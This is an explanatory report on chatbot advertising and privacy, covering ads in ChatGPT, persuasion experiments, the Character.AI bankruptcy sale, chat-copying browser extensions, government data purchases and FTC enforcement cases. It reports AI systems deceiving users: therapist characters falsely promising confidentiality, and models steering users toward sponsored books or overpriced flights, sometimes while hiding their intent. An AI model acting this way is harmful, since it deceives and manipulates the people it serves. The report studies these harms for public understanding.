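Microsoft had ads in its chatbot well before OpenAI did. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) reports that Microsoft had long shown search ads in Copilot and was then planning a feature that would draw on the whole session rather than only the latest question. Google has also extended its search advertising to AI answers. Advertisers that already buy search ads are eligible to appear there, and Google uses its usual auction and signals.

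Google's position on ads in Gemini may not last. Zoltan cites a 1 December report that Google had posted a job for someone to introduce them in the app.

In February 2026, Anthropic pledged that users would see no sponsored links beside their chats with Claude, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that Claude would not insert product placements users hadn't asked for. The pledge removes a strong commercial reason to profile users, but it covers only ads in Claude and doesn't rule out sending identifiers to other companies to advertise Claude itself. Anthropic could also change its mind. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

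### Do people notice, and does it work?

A chatbot could recommend a sponsor's product in the voice of an adviser, which a banner ad cannot do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well this works on 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each person browsed a real catalogue and chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the rest used a chatbot running one of five leading models.

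| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

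To calculate the detection score, each person is given the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias, and these shares are averaged. Most people did not notice the steering. When the chatbot was openly persuasive, 80.1% of the books named by those who did notice were sponsored.

The persuasion also lasted. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered the swap again, the share who kept their books fell by only about five percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade.

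Labels helped people recognise the promotion but did little to reduce its effect. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance, though this doesn't prove that labels have no effect. Books are also cheap and fairly harmless to buy, and people might be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

This experiment is weak evidence against ChatGPT's present ads, which appear in a separate box. The most similar condition was a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. Its users chose those books slightly more often than people using the search page, but the difference could have been due to chance. The large effect came from instructing the model to persuade, so OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of ChatGPT's answers matters much more than the label on the box.

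In an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), Tang and colleagues added personalised product placements to a chatbot's replies. Many participants detected the ads because the chatbot behaved differently from the ChatGPT they knew, and some told it to stop showing ads. The researchers warn that ads could be harder to spot in more capable chatbots. Participants were also unsure whether a product appeared because somebody had paid for it or because the model had learned to mention it in training, which makes hidden sponsorship hard to prove.

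Models generally follow such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price when the operator gently nudged them to. The paper also reports that a short request for a table of the options defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models. This is useful to people who suspect steering, but the book experiment suggests that most people won't suspect it.

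### Facebook's path or a different one

In a commentary for The New York Times, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in February 2026, compared the company's plans to Facebook's early decisions about advertising. According to PPC Land's summary, Hitzig warned that commercial pressure would tie OpenAI ever more closely to the advertising industry. Battelle (2026) made a similar comparison in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* the day after the launch. Battelle wrote that the ads looked "harmless enough", but so had Google's and Facebook's at first, and OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways for businesses to reach users.

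*Advertising Will Change AI*, published by dfewer on the website of CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, argues that advertising brings in a second customer with more money than the user, so the developer will gradually stop designing the product around the user's needs.

OpenAI replies that ads pay for free access, that conversations remain private from advertisers and that "Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers." It also says it does not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. In March it reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said users rarely dismissed the ads. It has not explained those measures in its announcements, and a low dismissal rate might mean only that people ignore the ads.

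In its first ten months, advertising in ChatGPT moved in the direction the critics predicted. OpenAI started with counts of views and clicks, then added the pixel and customer lists. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, along with more partnerships for measuring results. The November terms cover tools that rewrite an advertiser's material to suit a user's conversation. They also mention "business agents", sponsored chatbots that speak for a company. Ads rewritten this way are still separate from ChatGPT's answers, but they will resemble the answers more than the ads in February did.

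There is no comparable evidence for the critics' more serious prediction, that advertisers will come to influence the answers. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes the first detailed audit of ChatGPT's ads, by Emma Lurie and colleagues. They ran more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 ads, fewer than three per hundred conversations. The ads were clearly separate from the answers.

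Accounts the researchers designed to represent lower-income people were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 18% for an extra $10,000. The audit could not establish the cause. Advertisers' targeting or differences between the conversations might explain the pattern, so it is not evidence that OpenAI singles out poorer users.

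Audits like this can check what users see, including how often ads appear, whether they are labelled and whether any appear beside a question about depression. Researchers can also inspect what the pixel sends, as they have done with other companies' trackers on chatbots' own pages. Advertisers can confirm that their reports contain only totals. But outsiders cannot see what OpenAI does with the purchase data it receives, or confirm that its system ignores old chats when a user turns personalisation off.

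Researchers could partly test OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers by asking it the same shopping questions before and after a brand starts advertising, and comparing how often it recommends that brand. A large increase would be hard to explain unless the ads had influenced the answers, but a small one could also come from a model update or recent news about the company, and researchers would need OpenAI's internal records to identify the cause.

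## How data passes between the two industries through other hands

A chat can end up with advertisers or data brokers even if the chatbot carries no ads. The developer may go bankrupt and sell its records, a browser extension may copy the conversation, or another company's tracking code may collect it from the page. Personal data also moves the other way when a government agency buys records from a broker and has an AI model analyse them.

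### The sale of Character.AI

On Character.AI, people talk with invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a Justice Department filing from October 2026 reported by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*. The company behind it, Character Technologies, was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits over harm to children. On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company deals with its debts under court supervision and may sell its assets.

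The assets included users' conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Each chat is linked to a profile, an IP address and, for users the company flagged, a risk score. Some people told the "therapist" characters about eating disorders, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and the characters encouraged them to expect secrecy. The Consumer Federation of America sent the judge a report on this, which Rijo (2026) describes in *What the therapist bot heard*. In the federation's tests, the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential.

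Character.AI told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal data if the business was sold. The company argued that this clause permitted the sale. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and pointed out that the company had updated it on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. Business-transfer clauses are standard in consumer privacy policies, and OpenAI's policy has one.

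The date of the update matters because US bankruptcy law looks to the privacy policy in force on the day a company files. Under the rule in vLex's *11 U.S.C. § 363 Use, Sale, Or Lease of Property*, a company whose policy forbids it to pass personal data to unaffiliated buyers may sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if a court approves it after a hearing and with advice from a consumer privacy ombudsman. A company that expects to fail therefore has a reason to loosen its policy before it files. The Justice Department's office wanted Character.AI to produce the earlier versions of its policy and show how it had told users about the changes.

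On 27 October the office asked the court for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. Three days later the judge, Brendan Shannon, declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) reports that he had ordered the appointment by 18 November. Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist, became the ombudsman. An ombudsman cannot block a sale. Under the statute, printed in Justia's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), the ombudsman informs the court about matters such as the company's privacy policy and the potential losses or gains of privacy for consumers.

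The states had also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the service and its users' data. The company's template sale contract, filed on 5 November, included none of them, as Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On 14 November the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as an opening bidder for the app, the models and the chats. The LLC was one day old and offered $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities.

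Forty-two attorneys general objected that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and would let it resell the data. They asked the court to reject the bidder and argued that any sale must exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They also wanted to exclude models trained on that data (Jones, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that such conduct broke federal and state law (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). The judge let the bidder open the auction once the company agreed to reveal the bidder's backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors (Dupré, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, 2026).

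Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for a licence that covers some of the technology but not the chats. Character.ai said on 2 December that the deal was "not a sale of user data to a data buyer", since the new owner would run the service and users would keep their characters and chat histories (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It also said that under-18 accounts and their associated data would not transfer. The sale still needed the court's approval, and a hearing was set for 7 and 8 December.

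The company's distinction is fair. Someone who has talked to the same character for two years may well want the new owner to have the conversations, and a buyer interested only in data would have little reason to take on such an unprofitable service. But the owner of a working app could also sell data, so the terms of the sale matter more than the buyer's plans. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that the old privacy policy would bind a buyer, but the buyer could change it with users' consent, perhaps by offering them something in return. The attorneys general read the proposed contract as not binding the buyer to that policy. The judge could settle this by writing the policy's promises into the order approving the sale.

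Leaving out minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands. But if the company relies on the ages users gave, it will miss a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20. The exclusion also doesn't cover the models the buyer will get, which the company trained on users' conversations. Jones notes that Character.AI told the proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. The court could use those records to ask which models were trained on children's chats.

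Character Technologies decided to sell, and the judge had the power to stop the sale. The strongest legal barriers were the bankruptcy rule, which a transfer clause in the privacy policy weakens, and the federal law that bars companies from sharing data about children under 13 without a parent's verified permission. Adults had less protection because that law doesn't cover them.

AI developers can also get data through bankruptcies. Smalley reports that Google offered $10 million for personal data about the employees of Spirit Airlines, a defunct carrier, to use for AI training. Several members of Congress objected. The bankruptcy rule would probably do little to help those employees, because it concerns promises a company makes when offering people a product or service.

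### Browser extensions that copy conversations

A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking ads. Many extensions have permission to read the pages a user opens. Encryption protects a chat on its way to the developer's servers, but an extension works inside the browser, where the text is readable.

In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that hides a user's IP address from websites, was copying people's AI conversations and sending them to its operator. The copying had started on 9 July 2025, when an automatic update delivered the new code to people who had already installed the extension. It continued even when the VPN was switched off.

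Koi found the same behaviour in eight extensions, which were four products with versions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* gives user numbers for each version, which add up as follows:

| Product | Users in both browsers (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Urban VPN Proxy | 7.3 million |
| 1ClickVPN Proxy | 636,000 |
| Urban Browser Guard | 53,000 |
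| Urban Ad Blocker | 16,000 |

The extensions' users total just over 8 million, and Urban VPN Proxy accounts for 91% of them. It is unclear how many had chats copied, and some may never have opened a chatbot in the browser where they installed the extension. The targets included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, so people could have their chats copied whether or not the developer they chose carries ads.

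The operator, Urban Cyber Security, is affiliated with the data broker BiScience, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Urban VPN Proxy Accused of Harvesting AI Chat Conversations*. Koi says the conversations were sold for "marketing analytics purposes". The evidence that the conversations were copied is stronger than the evidence that they were sold, because researchers can inspect an extension's code but not its operator's sales. The Decoder accordingly wrote that the extensions were "potentially selling" the chats.

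Urban VPN Proxy advertised an "AI protection" feature that warned people about sharing sensitive details with chatbots. The copying ran separately from this feature, so turning the warnings off did not stop it.

The extension's operator made the decision, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers had no part in it. OpenAI could truthfully say that it had not sold a chat that a broker's affiliate had copied. Google was in a better position to intervene. Its Chrome Web Store rules forbid extensions from selling user data to data brokers, yet Urban VPN Proxy carried Google's "Featured" badge, according to Techzine's *AI conversations of 8 million users leaked via browser extensions*. Google may have awarded the badge before the July update, in which case the weakness was in how it checked updates.

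Market research companies get similar data through consumer panels, whose members agree to have their browsing recorded, usually for a small reward. This is much better than a silent update, but their consent is only real if they understand that the recording covers chatbots. Someone who joined a panel to share which shops they visit might not expect it to capture a conversation about their marriage, and their spouse hasn't agreed to the recording. The most useful rule would require panels to ask separately about AI conversations, with "no" as the default.

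### Tracking code on chatbot pages

Chatbot pages can also carry other companies' tracking code, and what it sends varies a great deal:

- It may report only that a certain browser visited the site.
- It may include the page's address and title. If the chatbot puts a summary of the conversation in the title, such as "Coping after a miscarriage", the title alone gives away the subject.
- It may record the contents of the page, as Microsoft Clarity did on the three smaller chatbots whose policies did not mention it.

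*Separate Lawsuits Claim OpenAI and Perplexity Are Sharing User Data* quotes press reports on two lawsuits. In one, an anonymous plaintiff sued Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, together with Meta and Google, alleging that they had disclosed transcripts of users' conversations for targeted advertising. The plaintiff then voluntarily dropped the case for unclear reasons, so no court tested the claims.

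The second lawsuit, a proposed class action, accuses OpenAI of sending users' queries, email addresses and user IDs to Meta and Google without proper consent. These remain allegations, though part of the claim resembles OpenAI's own statement that it sends marketing partners identifiers such as hashed email addresses. The allegation about queries matters most because OpenAI says it does not give these partners conversations. Proof that it sent the text of chats would contradict one of its central promises. If the plaintiffs can show only that it sent identifiers, the dispute will be about whether users agreed.

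Researchers can help answer the first question by recording what the code sends today, but that doesn't prove what it sent a year ago, and a developer can change the settings in minutes.

The developer is responsible for this route because it chose to install the code, even if an engineer accepted the default settings without realising what they captured. Plaintiffs in American tracking cases often rely on wiretap laws. Federal law generally allows an interception if one party to the conversation consents, and a website's owner may count as that party. California's law requires everyone's consent, which makes it a more promising basis for a claim. A simpler safeguard is for the developer to keep outside code off any page that displays a conversation.

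### Government agencies as brokers' customers

Brokers' data also reaches AI models when an agency buys the records and uses a model to analyse them. The Capitol Forum reported on 1 April that dozens of brokers in California's 2026 registry had disclosed selling data to, or sharing it with, the federal government, law enforcement or foreign adversary countries over the past year.

Buying data can let a government agency avoid getting a warrant. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court applied it to phone location records. The police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location history from phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that they generally needed one, because such a history reveals so much about a person's life.

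*Carpenter* concerned records that the government forced a company to hand over. Some agencies reason that buying data that any other customer could buy is not a search. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for purchased data. An agency that needs a judge's approval to demand a month of someone's movements from the phone company may thus be able to buy much the same history from a broker that got it from apps.

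Defenders of the practice say it would be odd to deny American investigators data that a hedge fund or a foreign government can buy. This is a reasonable argument for restricting the sale to everyone, but it doesn't justify exempting the government from a rule that exists because the government has powers, such as arrest, that a hedge fund lacks. In a report declassified in 2023, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found purchased data valuable but warned that it covered nearly everyone and was of a kind that agencies could once get, if at all, only by targeting particular people.

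The agency and the broker arrange these transfers themselves, and the people in the records usually never learn of them. Congress could require a warrant, and the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to do so in April 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. FTC orders have stopped certain brokers from selling sensitive location data, which reduces the supply but does not restrict the agencies.

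### What a language model adds

Governments could analyse location data long before chatbots existed. An ordinary database query can list every phone that was near a courthouse on Tuesday and show where each one was overnight. A language model makes three further tasks easier. It can process material that doesn't fit into columns, such as social media posts, complaints and transcripts. It can link a phone, a pseudonymous account and a name in a property register that probably belong to the same person. It also lets an analyst who can't write database code ask a question in plain English and get a written summary.

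These tasks once required people, and the cost of their time limited how many lives an agency could examine. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, an automated web search produced a profile of a computer scientist for under $3. At that price, a million profiles would cost less than $3 million, which a national intelligence service could easily afford. Most people have less information about them in public than an academic does, but purchased data could fill many of the gaps.

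Profiling more people also produces more mistakes. Even the best model in that experiment got nearly seven facts wrong per person, a rate that would put almost seven million false statements into government files if a million people were profiled. A traveller whom a border agency has confused with someone else may have no way to find out why officers keep stopping him.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

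The government's purchase of personal data became part of a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, as well as limits on autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with AI. He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life.

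The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it described as illegal. It said it needed to be able to use the model for all lawful purposes. On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and a supplier should not be able to add its own rules. When the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect military systems from untrustworthy suppliers.

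In a democracy, elected lawmakers are better placed than company executives to set limits on surveillance, and a limit in one company's contract no longer applies if the customer changes supplier. But the Pentagon's assurance that mass surveillance is illegal doesn't answer Amodei's argument. He was concerned with purchases that agencies consider legal, and a promise to obey the law gives little protection against practices the law permits.

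OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, tried to address this in the contract. In March 2026 it published wording that rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. That goes further than a promise to follow the law. The word "deliberate" leaves some doubt about whether the wording covers a project that targets foreigners but also collects Americans' records. Outsiders also have no obvious way to check compliance.

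Courts have reached different conclusions about the government's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in November. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. These decisions concern how the government may treat a supplier, so agencies remain as free as before to buy Americans' data and analyse it with another company's model.

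## What the FTC has charged each kind of company with

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sued several data brokers for selling data on people's movements, and several health services for sending users' details to advertisers. It has brought few cases about AI training. By early December 2026 it had announced no charges against OpenAI or Anthropic over personal data, though it was investigating both. The difference partly reflects what the companies did and partly what the FTC has to prove.

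### Deception and unfairness

Most of these cases rely on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choices. A chatbot company that promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days but keeps them for a year has deceived its users, even if nobody reads the chats.

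The FTC can charge a company with unfairness even if the company broke no promise. It must show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh the injury.

A dating site or chatbot publishes a privacy policy for its users, so the FTC can compare the policy with what the company did. A broker has usually made no promises to the people in its files, so the FTC has to prove unfairness, which means arguing about harm. A frontier developer is in both positions, because it makes promises to its chatbot's users but usually has no dealings with a runner whose race results its crawler has copied.

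How much a company paid in an FTC case is a poor measure of how badly it behaved, because the FTC can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can ask a court to order the company to stop, but the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that it can't use the same route to recover customers' money. It can still obtain refunds through a slower procedure or a settlement. The FTC can seek fines when a company breaks an existing FTC order, or a more specific law or rule such as the one protecting children's data. Facebook's record $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for allegedly breaking a 2012 FTC order on privacy.

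### Eight cases compared

All eight cases in the table ended in settlements, so the middle columns give the FTC's allegations and not the findings of a trial.

| Company | Conduct alleged | Harm alleged | Main remedy | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kochava, data broker (2022–26) | Sold precise location data without consent | Exposure of visits to places such as clinics and shelters; risk of stalking and violence | Ban on selling sensitive location data; checks on suppliers | None |
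| Gravy Analytics, data broker (2024–25) | Sold location data and sensitive inferences without verifying consent | Exposure of health, religion and politics | Ban on selling or using sensitive location data | None |
| Mobilewalla, data broker (2024–25) | Kept data from ad auctions and sold location data | Exposure of visits to sensitive places | Ban on taking auction data for other purposes and on selling sensitive location data | None |
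| GoodRx, drug discounts (2023) | Sent health data to advertising companies despite its promises | Exposure of illnesses and medicines | Ban on sharing health data for advertising | $1.5 million fine |
| BetterHelp, online therapy (2023) | Sent health data to advertising companies despite its promises | Exposure of the fact that people had sought therapy | Ban on sharing health data for advertising | $7.8 million for refunds |
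| OkCupid, dating site (2026) | Gave photos to an AI company, contrary to its policy | Users misled about who received their data | Ban on misleading users about privacy | None |
| Everalbum, photo storage (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and kept photos it had promised to delete | Users misled about the use of their photos | Deletion of photos and models | None |
| Amazon, for Alexa (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings and failed to honour deletion requests | Loss of parents' control over children's data | Deletion of some recordings; limits on training | $25 million fine |

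The FTC accused data brokers of unfair practices, while it mostly accused companies that dealt directly with consumers of breaking their promises. GoodRx and Amazon were fined under specific rules on health apps and children. Kochava paid nothing, although the conduct alleged against it affected far more people.

### Kochava and the trade in location data

The FTC sued Kochava, an Idaho company, in August 2022. The case concerned precise location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices, according to White & Case's *FTC settles with data broker Kochava over sale of sensitive location data*. Kochava allegedly also collected names, home addresses, email addresses and phone numbers and linked them to the locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC to Ban Kochava From Selling Sensitive Location Data* (2026). A buyer who saw that a phone had been at a clinic might therefore also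 have its owner's name.

Proving harm was the hardest part of the case. In May 2023 the judge dismissed the first version of the complaint because the FTC had not said enough about harm, but allowed the agency to try again. Kochava argued that none of the injuries the FTC described involved Kochava's own data. In February 2024 the judge wrote that this argument "misses the point", because the law also covers practices that are likely to cause injury, and harm from the sale of similar data was evidence of that likelihood. The judge also accepted that an invasion of privacy can itself be an injury. These rulings help the FTC against other brokers, although they come from one district court and were never appealed.

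The FTC and Kochava filed a settlement on 4 May 2026. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars Kochava and its subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, from selling or disclosing location data associated with medical facilities, religious organisations, schools, childcare centres, certain shelters and social services, or military and federal law enforcement sites. The only exception is for someone who deals with the company directly, has expressly agreed and has asked for a service that uses the data. The companies must also check that people whose locations they obtain from suppliers have consented. Within 90 days, they must de-identify older location data collected without express consent, or make it non-sensitive, unless they can show that people agreed.

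The order lasts 10 years from the day the judge signs it. On 3 June, Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) still described the settlement as proposed.

Three former federal officials, two of them from the FTC, welcome the case but criticise the order's terms in *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement* (Yale Journal on Regulation). They compare it with a 2024 order against another location broker, X-Mode Social, which could neither sell sensitive location data nor "otherwise use" it in its products, with some exceptions. The FTC left "otherwise use" out of the Kochava order. A broker under an order like Kochava's could note which phones visit fertility clinics and use that to decide who sees a client's ad, without giving the client a list of the phones.

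The criticism is mostly right, but there is one limit on Kochava's own use of data. The company must stop both using and selling people's data if the supplier checks do not confirm that they consented. The limit does not cover data from people who did consent, perhaps in a weather app whose notice they barely read. The former officials also write, mistakenly, that the FTC dropped schools and childcare from its list of sensitive places. Both orders include them, though the FTC did remove prisons, union offices and organisations serving particular ethnic groups.

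An order that covers only the sale of records is better suited to a traditional broker than to other companies. It would barely affect a platform or OpenAI's advertising in ChatGPT, since neither depends on such sales.

The Kochava order also does little to limit government purchases. Its ban on sales does not cover location data that federal agencies use for national security. The order's supplier checks have no such exemption, so Kochava would still have to confirm consent before selling a supplier's data to an agency.

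The FTC announced its cases against Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla in December 2024. Gravy's order is stricter than Kochava's because it covers use as well as sale. The Mobilewalla case was the first in which the FTC treated collecting data from advertising auctions for purposes other than bidding as unfair. According to the FTC, Mobilewalla gathered more than 500 million advertising IDs paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. Mobilewalla may now collect auction data only to bid, but the exchanges may still broadcast that data to other companies.

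### Health services that told advertisers about their users

GoodRx, which helps people find cheaper prescription drugs, had promised not to give advertisers their health information. According to the FTC, it sent details of users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others, partly through tracking pixels. In 2019 it also made lists of people who had bought particular drugs, such as those for high blood pressure, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target ads at them. The FTC could fine GoodRx under the Health Breach Notification Rule, which it had never enforced before. The rule requires some health services to tell people when someone obtains their data without permission.

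The FTC alleged that BetterHelp sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of more than 7 million people who had visited or used its therapy service. Despite the hashing, Facebook matched more than 4 million of these people to their accounts. Because the list came from a therapy service, Facebook learned something about the mental health of each person it matched.

OpenAI uses the same technique to advertise ChatGPT on social networks, but it tells users about the practice and offers an opt-out, whereas BetterHelp had promised to keep such information private. Having a ChatGPT account also reveals much less than having signed up for therapy. Still, OpenAI could not defend itself by calling hashed addresses anonymous, since the FTC rejected that idea in the BetterHelp case.

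The FTC charged GoodRx and BetterHelp, which had promised to keep users' health data private, but did not charge Facebook or Google for receiving the data. By the same reasoning, the telehealth site that sent OpenAI the address of a page about erectile dysfunction would face greater legal risk than OpenAI, especially if the site had promised its patients confidentiality.

### OkCupid's photos and Clarifai's models

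In the OkCupid case, the data went to Clarifai, an AI developer whose software recognises faces and estimates age, race and gender. Clarifai isn't a frontier developer, but the case is the FTC's clearest so far about one company giving another personal data for AI training.

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* traces the transfer to September 2014, when Clarifai's chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, emailed one of OkCupid's founders to ask for large sets of users' photos. According to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), Zeiler had realised that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". The two companies did no business together, but OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location information. Clarifai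 paid nothing and signed no contract, and OkCupid set no limits on how Clarifai could use the photos.

OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and related companies, or where the law required it. Before sharing the information with anyone else, OkCupid had to tell users and let them opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai was in none of these categories and that OkCupid did not tell users. After The New York Times reported on the photos in 2019, OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

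It took the FTC years to get the evidence. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* reports that the agency went to court in May 2022 to make OkCupid's parent company, Match, comply with a demand for documents. The settlement came on 30 March 2026, more than 11 years after the transfer.

Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), OkCupid and a Match affiliate must not mislead users about how they handle data or what their privacy controls do. The order lasts 20 years and requires neither a payment nor a privacy programme. Many earlier FTC orders did require a privacy programme, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement*. Since deceiving customers was already illegal, the order mainly adds reporting duties and the threat of fines if the companies do it again.

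Critics in Congress wanted a tougher settlement. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". The agency had no power to fine OkCupid for this violation, but it could have pressed for stronger terms on future conduct, as it had in other cases.

Clarifai deleted the photos after the settlement. It certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told Trahan's office on 16 April that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The FTC may have asked for the certificate, but its order against OkCupid does not mention deletion and does not apply to Clarifai. The deletion therefore appears to have been legally voluntary, even if Clarifai acted under pressure. Clarifai did not say how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It told Trahan's office that it had not shared the photos with anyone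 else, but The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that nobody knows whether models derived from the photos survive elsewhere.

The FTC did not charge Clarifai. Clarifai had made no promise to OkCupid's users, so a charge of deceiving them would have been hard to support. The FTC could have alleged unfairness, as it did against Kochava, Gravy and Mobilewalla, which also obtained data from other companies without verifying that people had consented. Training face recognition on dating photos without asking is arguably similar. But an unfairness case against Clarifai would have been harder, because the transfer was so old and training on a photo does less obvious harm than selling records of someone's movements.

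If the FTC continues this way, a consumer service that breaks its promises by supplying training data will face more legal risk than the AI developer that requests the data. This gives developers little reason to ask how a supplier obtained its data. An unfairness case against a developer that ignored clear signs that people hadn't consented would change that, but the FTC would have to persuade a court that the training caused substantial injury.

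### Ordering a company to destroy its models

In some cases the FTC has required model deletion, which means destroying the models a company built from wrongly obtained data. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the models, the most valuable thing it had made from that data.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about face recognition and kept the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those files and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement* described the deletion of the models as equal in significance to the new consent rules. The FTC had already included algorithms in a 2019 deletion order against Cambridge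 Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data.

The FTC used the remedy again in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers. According to the complaint, WW had offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their data without proper parental permission. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data and any algorithms built from it.

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed to similar terms in 2023 for a different reason. Its face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of them. Rite Aid had to stop using face recognition for security for five years, delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies to do the same.

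These models had narrow purposes, and each company could carry on without them. The remedy would be much harder to apply to a frontier model. Suppose a developer had unlawfully obtained a billion tokens of private messages and mixed them into 10 trillion tokens of other text. The messages would make up 0.01% of the training data. A court could order the developer to destroy a model that millions of people use at work, or let it keep a model that had learned from the messages. There is no reliable way to compromise by removing only what the model learned from them.

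Timing is another problem. A developer may replace its leading model several times in a year, while the OkCupid case took seven years from the newspaper report to the settlement. By the time an order arrived, the developer might have retired the model and used its answers to train the next one. A judge would then have to decide whether the order also covered the newer model and, if so, how many of its successors.

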